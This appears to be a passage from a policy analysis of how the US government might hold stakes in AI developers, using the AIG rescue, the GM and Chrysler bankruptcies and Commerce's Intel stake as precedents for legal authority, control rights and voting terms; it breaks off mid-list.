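A gift of shares, as in OpenAI's reported offer, would remove the need for money to buy them, but a public wealth fund would still need its own statute. The Treasury's general power to accept gifts covers shares only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt, so the Treasury could not put them into a permanent fund that pays dividends to citizens. The Commerce Department has a broader power to accept and hold property that helps its work. A small holding might fit under that law, but an annual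 payment to every American would be hard to justify as part of the department's work.

A 1960 case that Wheeler discusses bears on Huddleston and DeHaven's objection that such a gift may not be voluntary. A shipping company needed federal permission to sell two ships to a foreign buyer, and officials made it pay $20,000 for their approval. The company sued and won. The court objected that the money was irrelevant to whether the sale was in the public interest. If an AI developer donated shares while waiting for the government to allow the release of a model, and officials had linked the donation to the approval, a shareholder could make the same argument, and the board's consent would not matter.

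Shares are easier to defend as part of the price of a loan. Financier Worldwide describes how the Energy Department deferred $182 million of payments on a loan to the mining company Lithium Americas and received warrants for a 5 percent stake. The department could cite earlier loans on which it had done the same. An AI developer might accept similar terms on a federal loan for a power plant, if the project qualified. If the department exercised the warrants, it would again be unclear whether it had the authority to hold the shares.

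A condition on a defense contract is riskier because the department buys AI models from competing developers, and a stake in one of them would invite a challenge from the others. Equal stakes in all the bidders would reduce the conflict of interest, but a new entrant could still complain. Title III of the Defense Production Act is also a poor fit, because the president would have to find that American industry could not be expected to supply advanced AI without help, and private investors are already funding it on an enormous scale.

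The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is a further obstacle to control, because it requires an agency to get specific authorization from Congress before establishing or acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency. Wheeler cited the Act in support of his ruling on AIG. A nonvoting 5 percent stake is very unlikely to turn a company into an agency, but a majority stake that the government used to direct research, set safety policy and choose customers could well do so. The effect of a broad veto is less clear, because the government could stop the company from acting but could not run it.

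Weak legal authority is also more dangerous for a stake with control rights than for a passive one. Intel has had little reason to challenge the government's stake, because the government votes as Intel's board recommends. If the government used a veto to stop an AI developer from releasing a profitable model, the company would have strong reason to argue that the veto was void. The government would then have to defend its authority when it most needed the veto.

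An official who wants dependable control should therefore ask Congress for a statute. It would need to do at least the following:

- name the agency that may acquire the shares, and let it hold, vote and sell them;
- authorize control explicitly, if control is the aim, to satisfy the Government Corporation Control Act;
- provide money for purchases or permission to accept gifts, and say where dividends and sale proceeds go;
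- list the decisions that the government may block or order, and who in the government makes the choice.

Congress has granted such powers before. A 2018 law lets the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, buy minority stakes in projects abroad. For domestic companies, Press reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would let the Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital buy equity stakes, but would limit the size of its investments and restrict them to certain fields. A bill designed for defense suppliers might still fail to state clearly what the government may do with its votes, which is what an AI stake needs most.

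A federal statute could also override the state corporate law that protects founders' shares. Without such a statute, an agency has to work within each company's charter.

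## Taking a majority with a rescue loan: AIG

The US government controlled AIG for more than five months before anyone held AIG shares on its behalf. It made the rescue loan on September 16, 2008, but the trust set up to hold the stock for the Treasury did not receive the shares until March 2009. In the meantime, officials replaced the chief executive, stationed staff inside the company and took over some of its most important negotiations. They could do this because AIG had no other lender. The shares mattered later, mainly for electing directors and making money.

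### From loan to control

On Friday, September 12, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Monday, the estimate was at least $75 billion. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs tried to organize a private loan and failed. *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor TARP, says that the New York Fed took the banks' $75 billion term sheet and added $10 billion as a cushion. The banks' terms already included a 79.9 percent stake in AIG.

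The Fed's board in Washington approved the loan on Tuesday, September 16. That afternoon, the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, gave AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, two hours to get his directors to agree. Willumstad also learned that he would lose his job. Eleven of the 12 directors voted for the loan, since the alternative was bankruptcy.

AIG did not know exactly what it was giving up. As Wheeler found in the Starr case, Willumstad signed a signature page with nothing attached. AIG faxed the page at 8:44 p.m., and the government sent the final term sheet at 8:51. The Fed's board had approved warrants, but that term sheet listed the form of the equity only as "to be determined".

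The Treasury found a new chief executive for AIG in about three hours: Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate. He was meeting AIG's senior managers by the next morning. AIG's board formally appointed him on September 18, after its lawyer explained that it had agreed to his appointment by accepting the loan.

Sarah Dahlgren, who led the New York Fed's monitoring of AIG, testified that Geithner had told her "you are going to run it". The Congressional Oversight Panel counted about 25 New York Fed staff on site, supported by more than 100 people from outside firms. Wheeler put the whole team, including advisers who worked elsewhere, in the hundreds. AIG had to pay for the advisers.

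Over the following days, the government's lawyers replaced the warrants with convertible preferred stock that carried 79.9 percent of the votes. This had three advantages for the government:

- Unlike warrants, the preferred stock could vote as soon as AIG issued it.
- Exercising the warrants would have cost about $30 billion, because the government would have had to pay at least the shares' par value (their nominal value in the charter) of $2.50 on about 12 billion shares.
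- Existing shareholders did not have to approve the preferred stock. AIG's charter already authorized 6 million preferred shares, and the government needed only 100,000.

The third advantage was deliberate. One of the government's lawyers wrote on September 17 that "avoiding a SH [shareholder] vote we don't control is a primary goal". The Fed's board never voted on the change, which AIG's board accepted on September 21.

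The parties signed the credit agreement the next day. Insurance Journal's *AIG Signs Definitive Agreement with Fed of New York* (2008) describes a two-year loan at 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard benchmark for lending between banks, for a total rate of about 12 percent. If AIG had drawn the full $85 billion, it would have owed roughly $10 billion a year in interest, and about four-fifths of that amount would have been subtracted from the value of the government's own stake.

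Credit rating agencies thought the loan's terms were too harsh for AIG to recover, and in November the government cut the interest rate by 5.5 percentage points and extended the loan to five years. The Treasury also used TARP money to buy $40 billion of a separate series of preferred stock, and AIG used the proceeds to pay down the loan.

### Why the stake stopped short of 80 percent

Holding 79.9 percent of the votes gives almost the same power as holding 80 percent. The stake was kept just below 80 percent for accounting reasons, although the sources disagree about whose accounts were at risk.

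Wheeler found that the Fed's board wanted to keep the stake below the level at which the Fed or the Treasury would count as AIG's controlling owner. At 80 percent, the New York Fed would probably have had to put AIG's assets and liabilities on its own books. AIG had more than $1 trillion of assets at its peak.

The Congressional Oversight Panel focused more on AIG's books. Under "push-down accounting", a company with a new owner restates its assets and liabilities at values based on the price the owner paid. The rules at the time prohibited this when the owner held less than 80 percent, allowed it between 80 and 95 percent, and required it from 95 percent. A restatement could have changed AIG's reported capital and financial ratios when rating agencies were already close to downgrading it. The Panel's explanation fits the usual meaning of "push-down accounting" better, but in both explanations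 the 80 percent threshold was unrelated to votes.

The Treasury also had a model in its rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac earlier that month, when it used the same 79.9 percent. The trust's interest in AIG was lower, at 77.9 percent, because the Treasury had by then received separate warrants for about 2 percent.

### The trust

The government's lawyers doubted that either the Fed or the Treasury could legally own AIG's voting stock, so they put it in a trust. The New York Fed also wanted to keep its votes at AIG separate from its work on monetary policy and bank supervision. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) gave the votes to three trustees, each paid $100,000 a year, on these main terms:

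- The trustees had full discretion over most votes, including the election of directors, but they had to support certain charter amendments, one of which would have created enough common stock for the conversion.
- They could not elect anyone who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year.
- They could not join AIG's board or run the company.
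- They could sell the stock only with the New York Fed's approval.
- The New York Fed could remove a trustee for dishonesty or neglect of duty, but the agreement gave it no right to do so because it disliked a vote.

The trustees were less independent in practice than these terms suggest. One had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, another had served on its board, and the third was chairing the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch. They relied on the New York Fed for information about AIG and consulted it before choosing directors. The New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections*, a case study of the trust, notes that their independence was controversial.

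The trustees' instructions were also narrow. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), in *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*, told Congress that they had to vote in the best interests of the Treasury and aim to maximize the value of the stock. This suited a rescue, but a government that wanted trustees to give up some of a company's value for a public purpose, such as safety, would have to write that purpose into the trust agreement.

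### What came from the loan and what came from the shares

| Power over AIG | Where it came from | When the government used it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the chief executive | Condition of the loan | September 2008 |
| Staff on site, with access to information on AIG's cash | Credit agreement | From September 2008 |
| Approving major decisions that could reduce AIG's ability to repay | Credit agreement | Until January 2011 |
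| Electing 11 of the 13 directors in office in June 2010 | Voting preferred stock in the trust | From June 2009 |
| Naming the other two directors | Terms of the Treasury's TARP preferred stock, after AIG missed four quarterly dividends | April 2010 |
| Limiting senior pay | TARP law and the Treasury's investment contracts | From November 2008 |

GAO's count of two government-designated directors therefore left out the 11 whom the trustees had elected.

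The Fed had no legal authority to supervise AIG as it supervises banks, so its formal rights were those of a creditor. But AIG needed money, which gave the Fed much more power than those rights alone. In the fall of 2008, AIG was trying to cancel its credit default swaps, contracts in which it had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities. The New York Fed asked AIG to "stand down" and negotiated with the banks itself. It failed to get a discount, and the banks received full value on securities with a face value of $62.1 billion. The Panel thought the New York Fed was just "going through the motions."

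AIG deferred to the Fed on small matters too. When it was about to pay $175,000 in legal fees to settle a shareholder lawsuit, its lawyers first checked that the New York Fed had no objection. All of this happened before the trust had any stock.

However, a loan gives a government control only over a company that badly needs the money, and only until the company repays it. A healthy company could borrow elsewhere instead of accepting government control.

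### The shares AIG could not issue

The trust's preferred stock carried votes from the start, but it was hard to sell. The government would need to convert it into common stock to sell it on the stock market, and AIG did not have enough common shares to issue.

AIG's charter authorized 5 billion common shares, of which AIG had already issued about 3 billion. For the government to own 79.9 percent, the other shareholders' 3 billion shares had to be 20.1 percent of the new total:

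- The new total would be 3 billion divided by 0.201, or about 14.9 billion shares.
- The government would therefore need about 11.9 billion new shares.
- AIG had only 2 billion left to issue, which would have given the government 40 percent.

In November 2008, a group of shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that AIG could not authorize more common stock without a separate vote of the common shareholders. The government's lawyers considered the suit "potentially serious". Three days later, AIG conceded the point in court, and the parties then wrote the separate vote into the credit agreement. The trustees' votes would not count in it because the trust held only preferred stock.

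AIG put its proposal for 9.225 billion authorized shares to a vote at the annual meeting on June 30, 2009. Prost recounts that the common shareholders rejected it. Wheeler wrote that they never got a class vote on an increase, which can be right only if he meant the 19 billion shares specified in the credit agreement. Approval would have left room for only 6.2 billion new shares at that point, about half of what the conversion required. The defeat did not reduce the government's control, since the trust kept all its votes.

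At the same meeting, shareholders approved a reverse stock split, which turned every 20 shares into one. A reverse split does not normally change anyone's percentage stake, but this one applied only to issued shares and left the number of authorized shares the same.

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized common shares | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Issued | About 3 billion | About 150 million |
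| Left to issue | About 2 billion | About 4.85 billion |
| New shares needed for 79.9 percent | About 11.9 billion | About 596 million |
| Largest stake AIG could create | 40 percent | 97 percent |

AIG now had about eight times as many spare shares as the conversion needed. The split did not require a class vote of the common shareholders because it changed neither the number of authorized shares nor their par value.

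The trust eventually received 562.9 million common shares, about 33 million fewer than the table suggests, because the table rounds other shareholders' holdings to 150 million. After the 2011 recapitalization, the government's 1.655 billion shares were 92.1 percent of the company, so other shareholders held about 142 million. The trust's 562.9 million shares are 79.9 percent of the combined total of its shares and those 142 million.

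Wheeler rejected Starr's claim that the government had engineered the split to get around the class vote. He found that the main motive was to keep AIG on the New York Stock Exchange, which required an average share price of at least $1 and had set June 30, 2009, as the deadline. AIG's shares had occasionally closed below that price, and its chief financial officer testified that he had proposed the split for this reason. Wheeler found no evidence of a plan to convert the preferred stock, though he acknowledged that it might seem logical to infer one. The government and AIG first considered the exchange in 2010. The appeals court upheld his decision to deny relief.

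The voting record also hurt Starr's case. About 85 percent of the common-stock votes cast, including Starr's, were for the split. AIG had listed the two proposals consecutively on the same ballot and had warned in its proxy statement that the board could issue the newly available shares and dilute existing holders.

Whatever the motive, the split removed the common shareholders' power to block the conversion. A class vote on the number of authorized shares offers little protection if the company can reduce the number of issued shares instead. An investor who wants to keep that veto should ask for a charter provision that cuts the authorized shares in the same proportion as any reverse split.

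### The bonuses

In March 2009, the month the trust received its stock, AIG paid about $168 million in retention bonuses to roughly 400 employees of AIG Financial Products, the division whose swaps had brought the company down. The division had agreed in 2007 and 2008 to pay about $475 million over two years to keep staff from leaving. AIG argued that it needed people who understood the division's complex trades to close them safely. The payments caused an outcry in Congress and the administration, but lawyers for AIG, the New York Fed and the Treasury had all concluded that the contracts were binding.

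A majority of the votes gave the trustees little power over those contracts. They could replace directors, but new directors would have inherited the same obligations, and employees could have sued if AIG had refused to pay. The trustees had also agreed to stay out of daily management. According to the Panel, if the government had lent to AIG in bankruptcy, as it later did with GM and Chrysler, it would have been in a powerful position to terminate commercial contracts.

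The government had a better chance to limit pay before it provided the money. The New York Fed's credit agreement did not limit senior executives' pay, although lenders often insist on renegotiating it. The Treasury imposed limits in November 2008, but only on 57 senior employees. The New York Fed learned of the bonus program that month but did not tell the Treasury until the end of February. AIG had about 630 separate pay plans, so the Treasury was unlikely to find the problem without help.

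The government later recovered some of the money. AIG agreed to pay the Treasury a $165 million fee because of the bonuses, as a condition of a further investment of up to $30 billion. The fee was partly symbolic, since the Treasury was the beneficiary of more than three-quarters of AIG's equity and so bore most of the cost. Employees of the division also returned $45 million.

Later pay controls came from TARP rules. In June 2009, the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, as "special master" for pay at companies that had received exceptional help. AIG needed his approval for the pay of its 25 most senior executives, so unlike the trustees, he could refuse a particular payment. He also set the framework for paying its next 100 highest-paid employees. AIG's chairman complained that some of Feinberg's decisions drove away good managers and made it harder to repay taxpayers. Feinberg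 doubted that many people were leaving because of him. He approved $10.5 million for AIG's next chief executive, Robert Benmosche, most of it in long-term stock.

### The 2011 recapitalization

In September 2009, GAO still considered AIG's ability to restructure and repay the government uncertain. A year later, AIG and the government agreed on a way out. AIG wanted a better credit rating and access to private lenders, and the government needed shares it could sell. The U.S. Treasury summary of the terms treats the plan as a single transaction, so no party could accept one part and refuse another. On January 14, 2011, the following happened:

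- AIG paid the New York Fed $21 billion in cash, which cleared the debt and ended the credit agreement.
- The trust exchanged its preferred stock for 562.9 million common shares, passed them to the Treasury and effectively dissolved.
- The Treasury exchanged its TARP preferred stock for another 1.09 billion common shares, along with interests in two of AIG's foreign insurance businesses and a new series of preferred stock.

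The Treasury now owned 92.1 percent of AIG's common stock. The other shareholders' stake fell from about 20 percent to 7.9 percent. As partial compensation, they received ten-year warrants to buy new stock at $45 a share, about half a warrant for each share they held. They had no class vote on the exchange because AIG still had billions of authorized shares available to issue after the reverse split.

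The exchange was risky for the Treasury. It traded its TARP preferred stock, which had priority over common stock and carried a 10 percent dividend payable when AIG chose, for common stock. The main exchange valued AIG's common stock at $45 a share, 26.2 percent above the market price. At the market price, the Treasury would have received more shares and the private shareholders would have kept a smaller part of the company.

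The recapitalization changed the basis of the government's control. The government now had more votes at AIG than ever, but the New York Fed's right to approve major decisions ended with the credit agreement. The Treasury sold its first shares in May 2011 and its last in December 2012.

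## Taking ownership through bankruptcy: General Motors and Chrysler

At AIG, the government had to take its stake in an existing company, which had a charter, shareholders and a limit on how many shares it could issue. The government avoided those problems at GM and Chrysler by letting the old companies go bankrupt. New companies bought the brands and factories. The government, which was paying for most of the rescue, largely decided who would own the new companies and who would sit on their boards, and it made its most important decisions before it owned any voting shares.

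### Loans with conditions

In December 2008, the Bush administration agreed to lend $13.4 billion to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009) gives an interest rate of 3 percentage points above LIBOR, much lower than AIG's, but the conditions reached further into how the companies were run. Each company had to give up its private jets and show that it could cover its costs and repay the loan. It was also supposed to cut labor costs and persuade creditors to swap two-thirds of its unsecured debt for shares.

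The loan agreements also set goals that had little to do with repayment. SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting the Decisions of General Motors and Chrysler* (2010), an audit by the special inspector general for TARP, lists several, such as preserving American jobs, protecting retirees' health care and producing energy-efficient cars. The Treasury cited different goals at different times, and the Panel complained that this made it impossible to know whether losing money would count as a failure.

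GM and Chrysler submitted their plans on February 17, 2009. GM proposed to cut its plants from 47 to 32 and its workforce from 92,000 to 72,000. Chrysler described three options: continue alone with $11 billion in government loans, form an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat, or close down.

President Obama gave the review to a task force of senior officials, who relied on a small "Auto Team" at the Treasury. Steven Rattner, a private-equity investor, and Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had worked for the steelworkers' union, led the team. According to SIGTARP, nobody on the team had experience in the car industry, so they hired consultants.

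On March 30, Obama announced that the team had rejected both plans. GM had assumed that its market share would fall by 0.3 percentage points a year, but the team calculated that it had been falling by 0.7. GM got 60 days to write a tougher plan and about $6.4 billion more in loans. Chrysler got 30 days to reach a deal with Fiat, the only willing partner, and would receive no more money if it failed.

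GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, lost his job too. By Rattner's own account, he asked Wagoner to step aside a few days before the announcement. The chief operating officer, Fritz Henderson, replaced him. The Treasury had no votes at GM at this point, since its loan had come with warrants for nonvoting stock only. GM's board held the formal power to replace Wagoner, but GM could not survive without another loan, so the board had little freedom to refuse.

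### Selling the good assets to a new company

In an ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy, creditors vote on a plan that settles what each of them will get, which can take years. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code offers a faster route, because it lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with a judge's approval and without that vote. The carmakers used it as follows:

1. The old company filed for bankruptcy, and the US and Canadian governments lent it enough to keep operating.
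2. A new company, with government financing, offered to buy the assets it wanted and to take on selected debts and contracts.
3. The judge approved the sale, and the assets passed to the new company free of most other claims.
4. The new company gave shares to those who supplied something it needed, such as money, technology or a labor agreement.
5. The old company kept the unwanted assets and debts, and its creditors shared whatever it had received for the rest.

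Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30 and completed the sale of its assets to a new company, for $2 billion in cash, on June 10. GM filed on June 1 and completed its sale on July 10. The Treasury paid for GM mainly with a "credit bid", cancelling about $42 billion of its loans to the company instead of paying cash. The Treasury also worried that nobody would buy a car from a company that might disappear, so it lent the two carmakers $641 million to back their warranties. Both companies repaid the loans.

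Unlike AIG, the new companies could authorize as many shares as they needed. The old shareholders lost everything and had no vote on who would own the new companies. A government cannot use this method on a company that can pay its debts.

### Who owned what

| Owner of new GM | Share of common stock | What it had lent, or what old GM owed it | Directors it could name at first |
|---|---|---|---|
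| US Treasury | 60.8% | $49.5 billion in loans | 10 of 13 |
| Union health trust | 17.5% | $20.6 billion for retirees' health care | 1, with the union's consent |
| Canada and Ontario | 11.7% | $9.5 billion in loans | 1 |
| Old GM, for its unsecured creditors | 10% | $27.1 billion in bonds, plus other claims | None |

GM's chief executive held the thirteenth seat. The union health trust pays for the medical care of retired members of the United Auto Workers (UAW), and both carmakers had promised it large amounts of cash that they no longer had. The trust also received $6.5 billion of preferred stock and a $2.5 billion note from GM.

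The percentages come from the share counts in General Motors' *Stockholders Agreement* (2009), which gave the Treasury 304.1 million of 500 million shares. The trust and the old company's creditors also received warrants for 2.5 percent and 15 percent of GM, respectively. If they had exercised every warrant, GM would have had about 606 million shares, and the Treasury would still have owned 50.2 percent.

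| Owner of new Chrysler | Share at first | Share if Fiat met all its targets | Directors it could name at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union health trust | 67.7% | 55% | 1 of 9 |
| Fiat | 20% | 35% | 3 |
| US Treasury | 9.85% | 8% | 4 |
| Canada and Ontario | 2.5% | 2% | 1 |

Board seats at Chrysler had almost nothing to do with the size of each stake. The trust owned two-thirds of the company and could name one director, while the Treasury owned less than a tenth and named four, including the chairman. (GAO counted three government-designated directors as of mid-2010.) The Treasury had the stronger position because it was providing $8.5 billion, and the new Chrysler could not have existed without that money. Fiat contributed technology instead of cash, and its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, also became Chrysler's.

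Fiat could earn another 15 percent of Chrysler in three steps, by making efficient engines in the United States, selling Chrysler's cars through its foreign network and building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in an American factory. The government was using shares to reward Fiat for meeting policy goals, and most of the reward would come out of the trust's stake. If Fiat met all three targets, the trust's stake would fall by almost 13 percentage points and the Treasury's by less than 2.

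### The Chrysler lenders' objection

Chrysler owed $6.9 billion to lenders who had first claim on nearly all its assets. They received the $2 billion in cash, or 29 cents on the dollar. The health trust had no collateral for its claim, yet it got most of the new company and a $4.6 billion note. The three Indiana pension funds that challenged the use of TARP money held some of the secured debt, and objected that these terms reversed the usual order of payment. They also argued that the sale was really a reorganization without the protections a reorganization gives creditors, and that a slower sale or a liquidation might have raised more.

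The bankruptcy court approved the sale anyway. It found that a liquidation would have brought in less than $2 billion, and no other buyer had come forward. The new company gave the trust its shares in return for new labor terms, so the court did not consider them a payment on the old debt. The appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court refused to stop the sale, although it later vacated the appeals court's decision as moot.

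The court's answer is convincing if the collateral could not have fetched more than $2 billion, because the generous treatment of the trust then came at the Treasury's expense, not the lenders'. One reason for doubt is that four banks that had received TARP money held about 70 percent of the secured debt. Some creditors claimed that the Treasury had used this to pressure them. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that 92 percent of the other secured lenders had not opposed the sale, but the consent of banks that depended on the Treasury is weak evidence that the price was fair.

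### The ownership principles

On June 1, 2009, the day GM filed for bankruptcy, the Obama administration published four principles for its shareholdings:

- The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- Before investing, it could insist on conditions such as a restructuring or a stronger board.
- After that, it would behave as a commercial owner, stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the board.
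- It would vote only on central matters, such as the election of directors and major transactions.

The voting limits in the stockholders agreement applied only after GM sold shares to the public. Until then, the Treasury could vote as it liked, except that it had to support the candidates of Canada and the trust. After the public offering, it could still vote freely on electing and removing directors, selling or merging the company, and amendments that affected those matters. On anything else, it could vote only if shareholders could not otherwise make a valid decision, and it had to split its votes in the same proportion as the independent shareholders. If they voted 70 to 30 for a proposal, the Treasury's votes would also split 70 to 30, leaving the result unchanged.

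The limits were less strict than they appear, because a majority shareholder that can choose the directors does not need to vote on much else. They also applied to the Treasury only as a shareholder; the agreement expressly left it free in every other role and did not bind the rest of the government. One of those roles was lender to the new company, which took on $7.07 billion of debt to the Treasury, according to a General Motors filing.

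Other owners had different terms. The health trust held 17.5 percent of the shares but had to vote them all in proportion to other holders' votes, both before and after the public offering, so it had no influence beyond its director. Until the offering, GM needed Canada's approval to sell substantially all its assets, dissolve itself or issue shares below their market value. The Treasury had less need of a veto because it could block a sale or dissolution with its own votes.

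The information rights are the part of the agreement most worth copying. As long as the Treasury owned at least 10 percent of GM, the company had to send it a monthly report whose contents the Treasury could specify. The Treasury could also ask for any information about GM's finances, operations or business that it reasonably wanted. These rights continued after the public offering. A government that mainly wants to know what a company is doing could ask for the same clause without a majority stake.

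The Panel recommended that the Treasury move its shares in both companies into an independent trust to protect them from political pressure, but the Treasury kept the shares itself.

### Loans, directors and votes

The government got most of its power over the carmakers from lending. As a lender, it rejected their plans, removed Wagoner, chose Chrysler's partner and set the timetable. It also had a decisive say over major contracts. Christy Romero, the special inspector general for TARP, said in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Oversight of the SIGTARP Report on Treasury's Role in the Delphi Pension* (2013) that the Treasury made the decision on GM's agreement with the UAW. The Treasury required GM to finish its bankruptcy within 40 days or go into default. GM thought it needed 60 to 90 days but finished in 39.

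The Treasury's choice of the first board had a longer-lasting effect. No more than five of its ten directors could come from old GM's board, which ensured a change of leadership. In December 2009, the new board pushed out Henderson as chief executive and replaced him with its chairman, Edward Whitacre, whom the Treasury had selected. Daniel Akerson, another director chosen by the Treasury, succeeded Whitacre in 2010. Neither change required a vote by the Treasury.

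The Treasury's votes were its least important means of influence. At General Motors, it had little reason to vote out directors it had just chosen, so its 60.8 percent of the votes served mainly to stop anyone else from replacing them. The Treasury had already influenced Chrysler more than most majority shareholders influence their companies, although its 9.85 percent of the votes there was too small to elect a director.

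### The dealership closures

The closure of car dealerships is the best-documented case of government influence on the companies' business decisions. GM's February plan would have closed 1,650 dealerships by 2014, about 300 a year. The Auto Team told GM that this was too slow, which was one of its reasons for rejecting the plan. GM then decided to close 1,454 of its 5,591 dealerships by October 2010. Chrysler, which had wanted to shrink its network gradually, closed 789 of its 3,181 dealerships with about three weeks' notice. Bankruptcy made these closures possible because it overrode the state laws that protect dealers.

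The team reasoned that dealers of the same brand were competing with each other. GM and Chrysler dealerships sold fewer than 500 new cars a year on average, while Toyota's and Honda's sold more than 1,000. It expected that with fewer rivals, the remaining dealers would earn more and could spend more on staff and showrooms. Most of the experts the team consulted agreed. Two whom SIGTARP interviewed accepted the argument for cities but not for rural areas, where the American companies had an advantage because foreign brands had few dealers there. Close to half of the dealerships GM selected were rural.

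SIGTARP found that the Auto Team did not choose which dealerships would close. GM made its own selection, but inconsistently. It kept 355 of the 858 dealers that failed only its test of overall performance, and it could not produce records explaining why. It granted 64 of 935 appeals from dealers it planned to close completely.

The audit's more serious finding was that the team had not weighed job losses before telling GM to speed up its dealership closures, even though preserving jobs was one of the stated goals of the loans. The team first estimated the losses three weeks later, in a memo dated April 20. It expected the GM closures to eliminate about 43,000 jobs in the short term and 25,600 in the long term. GM thought such figures were too high because many of the dealerships were small. The Treasury said it strongly disagreed with many of the audit's conclusions. Bloom argued that it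 would have been wasteful to leave bankruptcy with networks that the companies would still have to cut.

GM officials said the final timetable was their own decision. That may be literally true, but the team had made further loans conditional on an acceptable plan and had said the pace of closures was a problem.

Congress then intervened on the dealers' side. In July 2009, the House voted to make both companies take back their former dealers. The final law, which Obama signed in December, instead gave dealers access to binding arbitration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry Restructuring and Dealership Terminations* (2010). GM later offered to restore 216 dealerships that it had planned to close and 450 that were going to lose some of their brands. Congress had made it easier for dealers to reopen after another part of the government had pressed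 the companies to close dealerships faster. The principles could not prevent this conflict, because Congress had never agreed to be a hands-off owner.

### The Delphi pensions

Delphi, a parts maker, was part of GM until 1999. When it became independent, three unions got GM to promise to top up their members' pensions if Delphi's plans failed, according to GAO. Salaried staff had no such promise, but their plan was fully funded at the time. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005. When its pension plans ended in 2009, they were about $7 billion short, and the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal pension insurer, expected to cover $6 billion of that. GM made up the difference for the union members, but the salaried retirees lost part of their pensions.

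Republicans in Congress accused the administration of favoring its union allies. Democrats answered that a GM executive had decided not to help the salaried retirees, because GM had already paid for their pensions in full. GAO concluded from public documents that the Treasury had deferred to GM's business judgment. But SIGTARP, which also interviewed the people involved, found that the Treasury itself had made the decision on the UAW members' pensions, although it had publicly described its role as advisory.

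SIGTARP is more persuasive on who decided, because the buyer in a Section 363 sale chooses which obligations to take on, and the Treasury was GM's buyer. Romero asked "Who would they be advising?" when she made this point at the hearing.

That does not prove favoritism, because the UAW could strike or delay the bankruptcy, and GM could not build cars without its members. The salaried retirees no longer worked for GM and "had no leverage to hold up GM's bankruptcy", according to the audit, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Obama’s car czar pressured GM to accept union pension demand*. Timothy Massad, a senior Treasury official, defended the payments as having "sound commercial reasons" (CNNMoney, 2013). But some of the union's leverage came from the Treasury's own 40-day deadline. Nobody tried to negotiate the top-ups, and GM's chief executive at the time told SIGTARP that this was because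 of the pressure to finish the deal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Delphi Corporation* reports that a group of salaried retirees sued the PBGC over the end of their pension plan. They lost on appeal in 2020.

### Executive pay

As at AIG, the government controlled pay through TARP's special master, Kenneth Feinberg, rather than through its shares. He tried to limit cash salaries and tie more of executives' pay to long-term results. His successor was less strict. SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) found that the Treasury had approved cash salaries of at least $500,000 for 70 percent of the executives it reviewed at GM, AIG and Ally, GM's former financing arm. The Treasury had also removed long-term stock incentives when the companies asked.

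The Treasury could have refused, but SIGTARP thought the companies had "significant leverage" over it. This was probably partly because the Treasury hoped to sell its shares at a good price and did not want to lose the managers who were supposed to raise that price.

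## Taking a minority stake without a board seat: Intel

The Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel without the board seats that the Treasury had received at Chrysler. It also promised to vote with the existing board and released Intel from most of the conditions on its federal grant. In return, it got a large economic interest and a financial penalty if Intel sold its chip factories.

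### What the government paid and received

Under the agreement of August 22, 2025, which Intel summarized in a securities filing, the government would pay $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million new shares. Intel had won the money in two separate awards the year before:

- **Main CHIPS Act grant:** Commerce paid the remaining $5.695 billion when the deal closed on August 27. It received 274.6 million shares, at $20.74 each.
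- **Secure Enclave:** This program makes chips for defense and intelligence agencies, and Intel was due $3.175 billion from it. The other 158.7 million shares went into escrow, to be released at a rate of one share for every $20 the government pays.

The government paid an average of $20.47 per share. President Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, so the discount was about a fifth.

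The figure of 9.9 percent overstates the government's stake. As Paisner's complaint explains, it compares the new shares with the number that existed before the deal. If Intel issued all the new shares, they would make up 9.0 percent of the larger total. But according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), Intel had released only about 16 million of the escrowed shares by late June 2026, and it does not count the rest as outstanding. The government therefore held about 290 million of Intel's 5.04 billion outstanding shares, or 5.8 percent.

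The escrow also has an odd ending. If some shares are still in it when Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave money runs out, the government gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, even if the government itself stopped paying. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the full 433.3 million shares at about $24 billion on November 6, or $55 each. At that price, with 143 million shares left in escrow:

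- If the government paid the remaining $2.9 billion, it would get shares worth $7.9 billion, a gain of $5 billion.
- If it paid nothing, it would get half the shares, worth $3.9 billion.

The government would make more money by paying than by letting the program lapse only if Intel's share price is above $40. Below that, it presumably still wants the chips more than the extra money, but a contract should not reward the buyer for failing to pay.

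The escrow has also caused Intel an accounting problem. Intel has promised to hand over shares for $20 each, so every rise in the share price increases the recorded cost of that promise. In the second quarter of 2026, this led to a non-cash charge of $12.5 billion. Intel reported a loss of $11 billion, but would have made a profit of about $1.5 billion without the charge.

### The promise to vote with the board

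Commerce must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against everything else. It never has to vote in a way that would break the law, and it can vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

1. An action that would violate the share agreement or the warrants.
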